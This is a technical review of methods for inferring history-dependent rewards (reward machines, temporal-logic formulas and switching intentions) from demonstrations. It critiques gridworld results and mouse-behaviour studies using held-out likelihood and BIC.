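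Ordinary annealing would raise the prior ratio to the power $1/T$ as well. At $T=300$, a prior ratio of 2.25 would become 1.003, so the prior would have almost no influence.

The prior favours simple machines. Each transition has a probability of 3/5 of staying in its node and 3/4 of giving zero reward, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other destinations and rewards. In the coffee building, a machine that switches nodes at every visit to the junction can produce exactly the true machine's behaviour, so more data could not rule it out. But only two of its six transitions stay in their node, against four for the true machine, so the prior favours the true machine by $(0.6/0.4)^2=2.25$ to 1.

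Keeping the prior at full strength can hide real but modest evidence for a more complicated machine. The search returns the machine that maximises $P(D|R)^{1/T}P(R)$, or equivalently $P(D|R)\,P(R)^{T}$. At $T=300$, a prior ratio of 2.25 outweighs a difference of 243 in log-likelihood. For the coffee agent at $\alpha=50$, the value Topper and colleagues use, one slip lowers the log-likelihood by 22 to 28, so this prior ratio can cancel the evidence of about ten slips.

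### Results on three gridworlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grids. In the first, the expert must reach a recharging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off at a towel before recharging. In the second, the expert delivers coffee to an office while avoiding decorations, and each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. The third has two coffee machines, and delivering strong coffee earns a reward of 2, while weak coffee earns 1.

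For each grid, they ran the search three times, kept the best-scoring machine, and computed an optimal policy for it. They then measured how much of the true reward this policy earned over 100 episodes.

| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstrations | Machines sampled per run | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
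| Coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the expert because the expert makes mistakes and the learner fully optimises the inferred reward. On the coffee grid, the gap is only about two standard errors, since each episode earns either 0 or 1 and 100 episodes leave an uncertainty of about 0.05 in each average.

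The search recovered the true machine exactly on the coffee grid, but got one transition wrong on the grid with two coffees. Stepping on a decoration while carrying the strong coffee should end the task, but in the inferred machine it leads to the node for carrying the weak coffee. An agent with the inferred reward would therefore continue to the office after stepping on the decoration, which it would have no reason to do under the true reward.

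On the recharge grid, the inferred machine rewards recharging while wet, so it lacks the rule about drying off, one of the rules that make this task depend on history. The expert rarely recharged while wet, so the demonstrations contain little evidence against rewarding it. The learner still earned the full reward, because the best route does not cross water. Reward earned is a reasonable measure for someone who wants a robot to do the task, but it can miss the mistakes that matter to an observer who wants to know whether the reward depends on history, because good behaviour avoids the histories where they occur.

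The experiments also do not test whether a Markovian reward would fit as well. Topper and colleagues gave the search the true number of nodes and did not fit a one-node machine to the same demonstrations, so the results do not show how much the memory contributes. The search could return a three-node machine whose nodes all give the same rewards, which amounts to a Markovian reward, but the procedure does not check for this. The search also rejects the all-zero machine, so it would find a reward even for an agent that acts at random. Topper and colleagues propose learning the number of nodes as future work. An observer could also choose the number that best predicts new behaviour.

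The paper's abstract reports a favourable comparison with an earlier method that learns yes-or-no tasks. The experiments include no score for that method because it was too slow to run on these problems.

### Learning the memory from the order of the labels

*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) splits the problem into two stages. The first finds how the machine's nodes are connected, up to a maximum number of nodes, and the second fits the rewards. The observer doesn't need to know the exact number of nodes or the reward values beforehand.

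The first stage ignores the agent's actions and looks only at which labels follow which. It borrows the objective from the study of the cookie building by Toro Icarte and colleagues. For each node $u$ and label $\ell$, let $N_{u,\ell}$ be the set of labels that ever come next in the demonstrations. The search looks for the wiring that minimises

$$\sum_t\log|N_{u_t,\ell_t}|,$$

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. A good machine is therefore one whose node and current label leave few possibilities for the next label. The second stage pairs each observation with its node and runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the pairs, with a separate set of label weights for each node.

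If the coffee agent alternates perfectly, minimizing this objective recovers its memory. With one node, the junction can lead to either room, so every visit to it adds $\log 2$ to the objective. With the two true nodes, each visit has only one possible successor and adds zero. But the objective depends on which labels follow, not how often they do. Once the agent has made one mistake in each node, both rooms can follow the junction in both nodes, and the objective is the same for the true machine as for a machine with no memory. The method therefore depends on clean demonstrations, and Saqur and colleagues checked that their gridworld demonstrations were optimal.

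A graph whose transitions predict labels can record the agent's route as well as its task. Four nodes are enough for the task of delivering both coffee and mail, but the search returned six. One of the extra nodes exists because the expert happened to pass location D on its way to the coffee.

Saqur and colleagues compared their method with two Markovian ones, maximum-entropy IRL and apprenticeship learning (which matches the expert's average features). All three learned to walk to a single location. On four tasks that require memory (delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations in order), only the method with the learned machine succeeded. On a simulated two-joint arm with 16 demonstrations, their method solved three of four tasks. It failed on the hardest task, whose true machine has seven nodes, and did worse there than the baselines without memory.

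These failures of the Markovian methods are weaker evidence than they look. The apprenticeship baseline used only nine high-level features of the gridworld, so it could not reward one corridor more than another. Markovian rewards on individual grid cells form a larger class, and an agent that never revisits a cell within an episode provides no distinguishing pair to rule them out.

### Choosing from a list of yes-or-no tasks

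Specification inference asks which tasks on a list of yes-or-no candidates the demonstrations support. The calculation is short for a maximum-entropy agent in a deterministic environment. Each trajectory then has a probability proportional to $e^\beta$ if it completes the task and to 1 if it does not, where $\beta$ measures how much the agent cares. Let $q$ be the share of all trajectories that complete the task when the agent acts at random, and $p$ the share of the $N$ demonstrations that do. With the best-fitting $\beta$, the log-likelihood exceeds that of a random agent by

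$$N\left(p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right).$$

A task scores well if the demonstrations complete it much more often than chance would.

Suppose the coffee agent starts each episode without coffee and makes two turns, and that it turns left and then right in all 20 demonstrations. Of the four possible episodes, one delivers a coffee and three reach the office. "Deliver a coffee" scores $20\log4\approx27.7$, and "reach the office" scores $20\log\tfrac43\approx5.8$. Both tasks are consistent with every demonstration, but an agent that only wanted to reach the office would probably have taken other routes too.

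Among the tasks that every demonstration completes, "do exactly what the demonstrations did" has the smallest $q$ and so always scores highest. The list of candidate tasks and the prior have to keep such tasks out. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use the causal form of maximum entropy, which also handles random transitions, and estimate the posterior probability of each specification. They also point out that yes-or-no tasks can be combined safely. "Recharge and avoid lava" has an exact meaning, whereas adding a recharging reward to a lava penalty may lead an agent to cross some lava.

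The earlier method that Topper and colleagues could not run comes from the same line of work. Before using any demonstrations, it must determine, for every pair of candidate tasks, whether the trajectories that complete one are a subset of those that complete the other. Its original experiment had 930 candidates, or about 432,000 pairs. The gridworlds above have millions of possible reward machines of a fixed size, which gives trillions of pairs and, by Topper and colleagues' estimate, weeks or months of computing. A list as short as 930 is practical only if the observer already has a good idea of the task. The method also cannot express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee, because each of its tasks is either completed or not.

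### Formulas in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", so a formula can describe a sequence of events. The delivery task can be written as "eventually the agent is at the coffee machine, and after that it is eventually at the office". Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2023) infer such a formula from an expert's recorded traces in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use formulas because numerical rewards are hard to interpret, while a person can read a formula and object to it.

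Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, searched for temporal logic formulas by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. They score how badly the demonstrations violate a formula in two ways, based on what actually happened and on what the agent could expect when it chose its action. The two scores differ when moves can fail. For example, an agent that slips into lava has violated "never touch lava", but its choice may have been the safest one available.

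Demonstrations show only what the agent did, so a very permissive formula fits them as well as the true one. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) addresses this by assuming that the demonstrator also tries to keep some cost function low, even if the observer is unsure what that function is. A formula becomes implausible if it would have allowed a lower-cost trajectory than the one demonstrated. Suppose the coffee agent wants to save steps. If its task were only to reach the office, it would turn right at once, so its detour to the coffee machine is evidence against that formula. The method also learns which regions of the environment the formula refers to, whereas most other methods need the observer to label them.

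Temporal logic cannot express everything that a reward machine can. A reward machine with two nodes can identify every second visit to a place, for example, but no formula in linear temporal logic can. Like yes-or-no tasks, formulas also omit the size of rewards.

### Asking a teacher

Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed set of demonstrations with a demonstrator who answers questions. Their method builds on L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton from two kinds of question:

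1. *Does this sequence complete the task?* The demonstrator carries out a sequence of subgoals in the environment and reports whether the task succeeded. If it did, the demonstrator also records several demonstrations of the sequence.
2. *Is this automaton right?* The method trains a neural-network reward on pairs of environment state and automaton node, computes the maximum-entropy policy for it, and measures how often the policy completes the task in simulation. If the success rate is too low, the method looks for a sequence on which the automaton and the environment disagree, and returns to the first kind of question.

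L\* separates histories much as distinguishing pairs do. If the task in the coffee building is to deliver one coffee, the continuation "office" completes it after "coffee machine" but not after the empty history, so these two histories must end in different nodes.

The experiments used a simulated aerial vehicle that visits types of region on a map, with three increasingly difficult tasks. The hardest was to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 again, with any other order counting as failure. An early automaton for this task accepted the right sequence but also accepted 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, because it did not treat a wrong visit as permanent failure. The method found the correct automaton for all three tasks within three rounds.

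Memarian and colleagues also ran two baselines on ten new maps. Memoryless IRL, which learns a reward from the environment state alone, had average completion rates of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.003 on the three tasks. The second baseline added four memory bits that record whether the vehicle has visited each region type, but cannot record a second visit to region 0. It reached 0.93 on the first task and 0.89 on the second, but only 0.11 on the third, where the full method reached 0.96.

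These figures are the clearest published case of a Markovian fit failing on history-dependent tasks. They also show that the wrong kind of memory is not enough, so an observer who tried only the four bits on the third task might wrongly conclude that history does not help. But they again measure task completion, not how much better the model with memory predicts the demonstrator's individual choices.

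Topper and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's answers reveal reward information that an ordinary IRL observer does not have. The answers come from the environment's success signal, so anyone able to carry out the sequences would give the same ones. The automaton therefore describes the environment's success condition, and the experimenter assumes that the demonstrator wants to meet it.

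In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), the learner starts with a set of candidate temporal logic formulas and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities from demonstrations, then queries a teacher to narrow down the candidates. Success is measured by how closely the final probabilities match the true formula, which is a more direct test of inference than the reward the learner earns.

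### Observing the reward itself

Many more methods learn reward machines from records that include the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) lists approaches based on discrete optimisation, logic programming, program synthesis, satisfiability solving and the merging of automaton states. All of them look for a machine that outputs the reward the environment gave after each recorded history. If an agent received 1 for delivering coffee to the office and 0 for arriving empty-handed, the record shows directly that the reward depends on history. The agent only collects data, so one that wandered at random would do. These methods therefore infer what the environment rewards. They do not infer which reward, if any, explains an agent's choices, and an agent may pursue something other than what its environment rewards.

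### Errors in the labels

Nearly all the methods above assume that the observer reads every label correctly. Parac and colleagues study what happens when the learner misreads labels, in a reinforcement-learning setting where it knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. An observer of behaviour alone has less information, so IRL would, if anything, do worse than their results suggest.

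When an event is rare, a sensor's positive readings are wrong more often than its accuracy suggests. In one example, coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 cells of a grid, and a sensor detects them with 99% accuracy. Because most cells have no machine, a 1% false alarm rate means that a positive reading is correct only 65% of the time. If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor gives two more positive readings, a learner that treats each reading as fresh evidence raises its belief that the cell has a machine from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the repeated readings add no new information.

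ISA, which assumes its labels are correct, solved the gridworld tasks with perfect labels, but its performance fell sharply when a single sensor was 90% or 80% reliable. Under noise, it did not converge on a patrol of four locations. Parac and colleagues' method samples several possible clean versions of each noisy label sequence and gives more weight to those that come up often. It then looks for a small machine that fits versions carrying most of the weight, much as weighted MAX-SAT tolerates a few false pairs. It usually performed nearly as well as a machine written by hand. With 80% reliable sensors, it handled patrols of up to three locations, did worse on four and failed badly on five, because long sequences without an error become rare.

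ISA must satisfy every example and provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many steps. The weighted version loses this guarantee because it tolerates errors. It can in principle alternate forever between two incomplete machines, though Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

Label errors can hide a history-dependent reward or imitate one. Suppose the observer of the delivery agent confuses the coffee machine with the office one time in ten. The agent then appears to turn left 82% of the time after the office and 15% after the machine, when the true figures are 90% and 6%. The observer can still detect the distinguishing pair, but the agent looks more careless than it is, so estimates of $\alpha$ or the size of the reward will be too low.

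The opposite error can occur in the building with two wings, where the memoryless agent turns left 70% of the time in the east wing and 30% in the west, and changes wings after every turn. Suppose the observer's location sensor confuses the wings one time in ten. When the sensor reads "west" and then "east", the agent is almost certainly in the east wing and turns left about 70% of the time. When it reads "east" twice in a row, one of the readings must be wrong. The agent is equally likely to be in either wing, so it turns left 50% of the time. The observer therefore finds a distinguishing pair even though the agent's choices depend only on its location.

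The 2026 method by Shehab and colleagues infers the labels from raw states, so it would avoid the first error. It would not avoid the second, because the recorded state itself is wrong in the two wings.

### Inputs, outputs and guarantees

| Method | What the observer supplies besides demonstrations | What the method returns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | Labels, transition probabilities, number of nodes, possible reward values | One reward machine with rewards | Finds the best-scoring machine only in the limit of a long, slowly cooled search |
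| Saqur and colleagues | Labels, a maximum number of nodes, an environment in which to test policies | A machine with label weights for each node | None, and noisy demonstrations can hide the memory |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | A list of yes-or-no tasks with prior probabilities, transition probabilities | A probability for each task | Correct probabilities if the true task is on the list and the agent is maximum-entropy optimal |
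| Afzal and colleagues | Labels that the formula can refer to | A temporal-logic formula | Fitting the traces does not make the formula unique |
| Memarian and colleagues | Labels, a demonstrator who tests sequences, the environment's success signal | An automaton and a neural-network reward | L\* finds the smallest correct automaton if every wrong one meets a counterexample |
| Shehab and colleagues | Exact action probabilities after chosen histories, bounds on nodes and labels | Labels and the wiring of a machine | Long enough histories exclude every wiring that any longer history could exclude |
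| Parac and colleagues | Noisy labels with their error rates, the outcome of each episode | A machine for the environment's reward, not the agent's | None, because weighted examples can make the search cycle |

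## Comparing the two models on held-out behaviour

Topper and colleagues did not fit a one-node machine alongside the larger one. Doing so would help, but it would not show whether a good fit comes from the reward machine's memory, which a Markovian reward lacks, or from its reward, which a plain table of the agent's habits lacks. To separate the two, an observer needs four models: with and without memory, each with and without a reward.

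### Four models of the same decisions

| Model | What it predicts an action from | What the observer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | The present state | Action probabilities for each state |
| History policy | The present state and a summary of the past, such as the last few states or a node | Action probabilities for each state and summary |
| Markovian reward | The present state, by planning for the reward | Rewards |
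| Reward machine | The present state and the node, by planning for the reward | Rewards and the wiring between nodes |

If the history policy predicts new decisions better than the memoryless policy, the agent's choices depend on the past. This comparison applies the distinguishing-pair test to the whole dataset and does not use rewards.

Comparing a reward model with a policy that has the same memory tests whether a reward can explain the agent's choices with fewer parameters. If the reward can take any value for each state, node and action, the two models always predict equally well, because the log-policy reward reproduces the policy. The comparison is therefore informative only when the observer restricts the reward. In the patrol task on the 4-by-4 grid, a history policy with the right four nodes has up to $16\times4\times3=192$ free probabilities, while a reward machine whose reward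 depends only on node and label has 16 rewards. If those 16 numbers predict new moves as well as the 192 do, the agent's choices in different cells are related in the way that planning for a reward would produce. The coffee building is too small for this test, since the history policy there has only two free probabilities.

Comparing the reward machine directly with the Markovian reward can mislead. The reward machine would predict much better for an agent that follows the rule "go the opposite way from last time", even though that agent has no reward. Evidence for a history-dependent reward therefore requires two results: the history policy predicts held-out behaviour better than the memoryless one, and the reward machine predicts it about as well as the history policy with fewer parameters.

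The models also differ in what they predict when the environment changes. If someone swaps the coffee machine and the office, a history policy that turns left when the agent has no coffee still turns left, now towards the office. The delivery machine predicts a right turn, because planning in the new layout leads to the coffee machine. The history policy cannot adapt in this way because it is a table of action probabilities, without a goal or a map.

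However, a reward model makes a new prediction only if its reward is restricted. The log-policy reward $\lambda\log\pi(a|s,u)$ makes the old policy optimal under any transitions, so after the swap a machine with this reward predicts the same left turn as the history policy. Rewards defined on labels give the new prediction if the agent replans after the change.

### Three ways to score a fit

**Held-out likelihood** is the probability that a fitted model gives to behaviour not used in fitting it. Observers usually report the average logarithm per decision,

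$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(a_t\,|\,s_t,h_t),$$

in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A uniform guess between two actions scores −0.693, and a perfect prediction scores 0. In five-fold cross-validation, the observer holds out each fifth of the data in turn and averages the five scores.

Holding out whole episodes or whole animals is safest, because neighbouring decisions share circumstances such as hunger. The observer must also make every choice, including the number of nodes and the starting point of the search, without using the held-out data. These choices usually require a third portion of data.

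If a coffee agent slips 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of making no slips in ten visits to a rare history. A history policy fitted to ten visits without a slip would give slips a probability of zero, and one slip after that history in the held-out data would send the policy's score to minus infinity. A common remedy is to add one imaginary turn in each direction to the counts.

**Marginal likelihood** uses all the data at once. It averages a model's likelihood over its prior,

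$$P(D|M)=\int P(D|\theta,M)\,P(\theta|M)\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A flexible model spreads its prior over many possible behaviours, most of which fit badly, so its average suffers unless the flexibility was needed. For a reward machine the average also runs over wirings.

**The Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** approximates the marginal likelihood when data are plentiful. Given $N$ decisions, the data narrow each continuous parameter to a range proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the share of the prior that fits well is also proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Each parameter therefore lowers the log marginal likelihood by about $\tfrac12\ln N$. BIC favours a model with $k$ extra parameters if those parameters raise the best log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln N$.

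### What the coffee agent's memory is worth

Round the coffee agent's probabilities, so that it turns left 90% of the time without coffee and 10% with it, and half of its visits to the junction are of each kind. A memoryless model predicts left half the time and scores −0.693 per decision. A model that knows whether the agent has coffee scores

$$0.9\ln0.9+0.1\ln0.1=-0.325.$$

The memoryless model therefore loses 0.368 nats per decision. Suppose that the two-node machine has five extra parameters. With 20 decisions, the machine gains 7.4 nats against a penalty of $2.5\ln20=7.5$, so BIC narrowly favours the memoryless model. BIC favours the machine from 21 decisions onward, and with 100 decisions the machine gains 36.8 nats against a penalty of 11.5.

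Weaker habits take far longer to detect. If an agent turns left 50% of the time without coffee and 60% with it, modelling the memory improves the log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per decision, so the improvement outweighs the penalty for five extra parameters only after about 4,100 decisions.

### Counting a machine's parameters

The figure of five extra parameters is a compromise between two counts. With rewards on labels, the two-node machine has six rewards, three more than the single-node machine. Counting its six transitions as well gives nine extra parameters.

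| Decisions | Gain from the memory | Penalty for 3 parameters | Penalty for 5 | Penalty for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 36.8 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 20.7 |

With 20 decisions, the verdict depends on how the observer counts. With 100, it does not.

None of these counts is quite right, because BIC's argument applies to continuous parameters that the data can narrow down. A transition is a discrete choice between nodes, so its penalty stays fixed as the data grow. Only two of the 64 wirings of a two-node machine track the coffee, so if all 64 have equal prior probability, the penalty for the right memory is $\ln32\approx3.5$ nats.

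The count of six rewards is also too high, because together they determine only two quantities the observer can see, the left-turn probabilities with and without coffee. The remaining degrees of freedom are reward shaping, which doesn't change those probabilities.

The marginal likelihood avoids both problems here. Suppose that in 20 decisions the agent turned left on 9 of 10 visits without coffee and 1 of 10 with it, and put a uniform prior on each left-turn probability. The memoryless model gives this record a probability of $10!\,10!/21!$, or about 1 in 3.9 million. With the memory known, the two probabilities give $(9!\,1!/11!)^2$, or 1 in 12,100, about 320 times as high. Dividing by 32 for the unknown wiring leaves odds of at least 10 to 1 for the machine. BIC with five parameters preferred the memoryless model on the same 20 decisions.

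### Choosing the number of nodes

Adding nodes never worsens the best fit to the training data. The observer therefore fits machines with one node, two nodes and so on, scores each on held-out episodes, and stops when the score levels off or falls. If several sizes score about equally, the smallest is the sensible choice. The chosen size reflects only the nodes that affect behaviour in this environment, so held-out scores could not have given a reason to include the designer's fourth node in the stacking task with the bad state.

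Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, chose a history length in this way for nine mice. In each trial a mouse picked one of two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once the mouse was choosing correctly 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The state in their model is a list of the last few choices and outcomes. They tried lists of one to five trials on 64 sessions, with five-fold cross-validation, and the held-out score peaked at three trials. The number of possible lists quadruples with each added trial, reaching 1,024 at five trials. With about 87 trials per session, the 64 sessions then provide only about five trials per list.

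This result supports a history-dependent policy, but it provides little evidence about whether the reward depends on history. First, Zhu and colleagues fit a separate reward for every list and action, and the best fit under their method reproduces the observed choice frequencies, so the reward model and the history policy coincide. Second, even a mouse that wants only water would need to remember recent trials, because it has no other way to know which spout is delivering water.

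The cookie building has the same structure. The reward is 1 for eating a cookie, and *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that the smallest machine that predicts this reward gives the agent no memory. But the agent needs memory to find the cookie. An observer who chose the number of nodes that best predicted the agent's movements would therefore find several, and they would reflect the search for the cookie, not the reward.

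### Testing the procedure on agents with known rewards

Before fitting the two models to an animal's behaviour, an observer can simulate agents with known rewards, record as much behaviour as the real dataset contains, and run it through the same procedure. If the procedure fails to detect that a simulated agent's reward depends on history, its failure to detect this in the animal is little evidence that the animal's reward is Markovian.

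Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, present a method called SWIRL and test it in this way. SWIRL assumes that an animal moves between hidden modes, such as seeking water and going home, each with its own reward. It comes in four versions:

- In I-1 and I-2, the next mode depends only on the present mode. In S-1 and S-2, it also depends on the animal's location.
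- In I-1 and S-1, rewards depend on the present state. In I-2 and S-2, they depend on the previous state as well.

Ke and colleagues simulated an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that alternated between a home reward and a water reward. The agent received the water reward for arriving at the port and for leaving it, but not for staying. They fitted the models to 80% of 200 trajectories, each 500 steps long, and scored them on the rest. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately, and only S-1 and S-2 reliably identified which mode the agent was in. S-2 still performed reasonably well when they scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the fitting data.

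The water reward fits the Markovian form $r(s,a,s')$, because it depends only on the present and previous locations, which make up one move. Ke and colleagues call it non-Markovian because of that dependence on two locations. When the agent chooses its next action, it has already collected the reward for arriving where it is, so that reward cannot favour one action over another. The best behaviour in the water mode is to leave the port if the agent is there and otherwise to approach it, which requires no memory. The simulation therefore shows that SWIRL can recover rewards on moves and switches between goals, but it does not test whether SWIRL can recover a reward with memory.

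A reward based only on locations must cover at least three successive locations to make the agent's choice depend on where it came from. The coffee agent's reward does, since the agent is rewarded for visiting the machine, junction and office in that order. SWIRL's general definition also lets the reward vary with the current action, in which case two locations would be enough, but the simulated reward does not vary with the action.

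Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, built a simulated agent whose goals do depend on a longer past. The agent heads for one corner of a grid, and a hidden frustration counter $c$ goes up by one each time it hits a barrier. It then switches to the opposite corner with probability $\min(0.15c,\,0.9)$, and the counter resets when it switches. Their method, PRISM, gives each goal (or "intention") a Markovian reward. It infers which goal is active with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past. On 1,024 trajectories, PRISM had the best held-out score.

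HIQL, the earlier method of Zhu and colleagues, scored almost as well on the same test, although it assumes that the next goal depends only on the present one and so cannot represent the counter. Its error was clearer in the reward it recovered for the second goal. The held-out likelihoods of a model with the right kind of memory and one with the wrong kind may therefore differ only slightly, and the observer can use a simulation to estimate how small a gap to expect.

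*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also tests its method on a gridworld and a simulated lunar lander with known rewards before applying it to mice.

The simulated agents of Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues all switched goals, so these tests measure how often a method detects real history dependence. An observer also needs to know how often it reports history dependence in agents that have none. If an agent turns left at the junction half the time regardless of the past, and BIC is used to compare a memoryless policy with a history policy that has one more parameter, the history policy wins by chance roughly 8% of the time with 20 decisions and 3% with 100. Searching through many reward machines for the best one raises these rates, and simulating memoryless agents is the easiest way to find out by how much. Simulating agents that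 follow a habit with memory but no reward would also show how often the method wrongly attributes such a habit to a reward machine.

### Mice in a labyrinth

In the most studied test on real behaviour, ten water-restricted mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. A port at one end of the maze dispensed water at most once every 90 seconds. The environment's reward therefore depends on history, at least if the recorded state is only the mouse's location.

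Zhu and colleagues compared models with one to four intentions, where each intention has its own Markovian reward and the agent switches between them at random. They used 200 short trajectories and held out 20%. The held-out score rose as they added intentions, but BIC was lowest at two, which they named "thirsty" and "tired". On 207 trajectories from mice with free access to water, they again chose two, "exploring" and "tired". Their method, HIQL, also beat the method of *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, in which the reward changes smoothly over time.

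The scores are somewhat optimistic because Zhu and colleagues used the test set to select models as well as to evaluate them. They ran each HIQL model from ten starting points and kept the one with the highest likelihood on the test set. Models with more intentions have more ways to get stuck in a poor fit, so this selection may raise their scores more.

The labyrinth also shows how much it can matter which parameters are counted. With 127 states and 4 actions, each intention has 508 rewards but only 381 free action probabilities. On 200 trajectories of about 20 steps, counting the 127 extra parameters would add about 530 nats to the BIC penalty for each intention, or 0.13 nats per decision.

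The comparison supports the view that the agent's behaviour depends on more than its present location, because a hidden intention carries information from earlier steps. All the rewards in the comparison are Markovian, so it does not test whether the reward within an intention depends on history.

Ke and colleagues used longer recordings of the mice on restricted water, 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, and held out 20%. They chose three modes, which they interpreted as water, home and explore. The held-out score improved when the next mode could depend on location, and also when the reward could depend on the previous location. S-2, which allows both, scored highest of the four versions. In its explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the port is 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes sense because the port will not give water again for 90 seconds.

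S-2's advantage over S-1 is weak evidence for a history-dependent reward. If the fitted rewards depend on locations alone, as the published maps do, then S-2 differs from S-1 only in allowing rewards on moves. The versions that Ke and colleagues ran with three and four locations are stronger evidence. They scored higher still, and they allow a mouse's choice within one mode to depend on where it came from.

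That dependence could still come from the policy rather than the reward. In a branching maze, the previous location gives the mouse's direction of travel, so a mouse that prefers not to turn round would show the same dependence. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on earlier locations to guide its decisions, which also explains the dependence by the policy. A history-dependent policy fitted to the same recordings would show whether a history-dependent reward adds anything, but their labyrinth comparison does not include one.

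The evidence for location-dependent switching is more relevant to reward machines. SWIRL's modes resemble a reward machine's nodes, and in S-1 and S-2 the location just visited helps to determine the next mode, much as a label moves a reward machine between nodes. But SWIRL's switches are random, and each mode's policy maximises its own reward as if the mode would last forever, whereas an agent with a reward machine plans across nodes. Two modes with Markovian rewards, "fetch" and "deliver", would fit the coffee agent well without a history-dependent reward, so switching between goals could also explain its behaviour.

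Sheng and colleagues ran PRISM, which uses a recurrent network to model switches between intentions, on the same 238 trajectories with five-fold cross-validation. It scored −0.65 nats per decision against −0.73 for S-2, so it gave the mice's actual moves about 8% more probability on average. Since PRISM's rewards are Markovian within each intention, its better score suggests that a history-dependent choice between intentions can account for at least as much of the behaviour as S-2's richer rewards do.

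This comparison is questionable because, as Sheng and colleagues define the model, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step. The network's output weights the policies that predict the same action. If the test score follows this definition, the network can favour whichever intention makes the observed action likely, and part of the advantage comes from information that would not be available in a real prediction. Feeding the network only earlier actions would remove the doubt.

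BIC is also useless for models like PRISM, whose network has about 50,000 parameters. With 119,000 decisions, the penalty would be about 2.5 nats per decision. A uniform guess among four actions loses only 1.39 nats, so BIC would favour uniform guessing over the network even if the network predicted every move perfectly. Held-out likelihood avoids this problem because it doesn't require a parameter count.

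Shehab and colleagues demonstrate their method for learning reward machines partly on data from experiments with mice. Their search for the machine's transitions does not assume a reward, so the machine it finds describes only a memory that the mouse's policy uses. To attribute that memory to a reward, an observer would still have to show that rewards on the machine's labels predict new choices as well as the machine's action probabilities do.

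All the scores above come from the maze in which the models were fitted, where a reward and a policy with the same memory can score equally well. Moving the water port would be a harder test of all these models. A policy table would predict that the mouse goes to the old location, while a reward for drinking, combined with the map of the maze, would predict a new route.

### Mice with no task

In their other experiment, Ke and colleagues used recordings of mice in an empty arena with no explicit reward. An existing program had divided the behaviour into "syllables" such as grooming, sniffing and running. They kept the nine most common, merged repeats, and used 159 trajectories of 300 syllables each. The state is the current syllable and the action is the next one.

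The models with simpler rewards scored higher on held-out behaviour, S-1 above S-2 and I-1 above I-2. Ke and colleagues conclude that this behaviour has only Markovian dependence at the level of actions, but they note that merging repeated syllables makes the time between steps uneven, which could hide an effect of the past. S-2 also has more to estimate, with up to 729 rewards per mode, one for each combination of two syllables and an action, against 81 for S-1. Its lower held-out score means that any extra dependence was too weak to estimate from this much data, so a weak dependence may still exist.

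This experiment also compares SWIRL with two hidden Markov models that have the same kind of hidden modes but learn a policy directly, as the probability of each next syllable, without a reward. All four versions of SWIRL beat both, and Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour.

That conclusion is stronger than the result allows. Here every action leads to its own next state, and S-1 has a free reward parameter for each state and action. The log-policy reward can therefore reproduce any table of probabilities that the corresponding hidden Markov model could learn, and the two models can express the same patterns. The advantage must come from how the methods estimate their parameters, for example from a better search or a mild preference for smoother policies. It would be better evidence if a reward restricted to a few features still matched the policy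 models.

The comparison should include a memoryless policy because the single-reward baseline appears weak. Maximum-entropy IRL scored −2.206 on these data. If that figure is per decision, as its size suggests, it is slightly worse than a uniform guess among nine syllables, which scores −2.197. A memoryless policy, such as a table of how often each syllable follows each of the others, should do at least as well as guessing, so beating this baseline is little evidence that the mice have more than one goal.

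Ke and colleagues also had evidence beyond the behaviour, because the recordings included dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region. The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48 in two of S-1's five modes, and at between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three. If the inferred rewards are mostly the policy in another form, these correlations could mean only that dopamine tracks how often a mouse makes each transition. Correlating dopamine with the transition frequencies would test this.

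## Ruling out other causes of history-dependent behaviour

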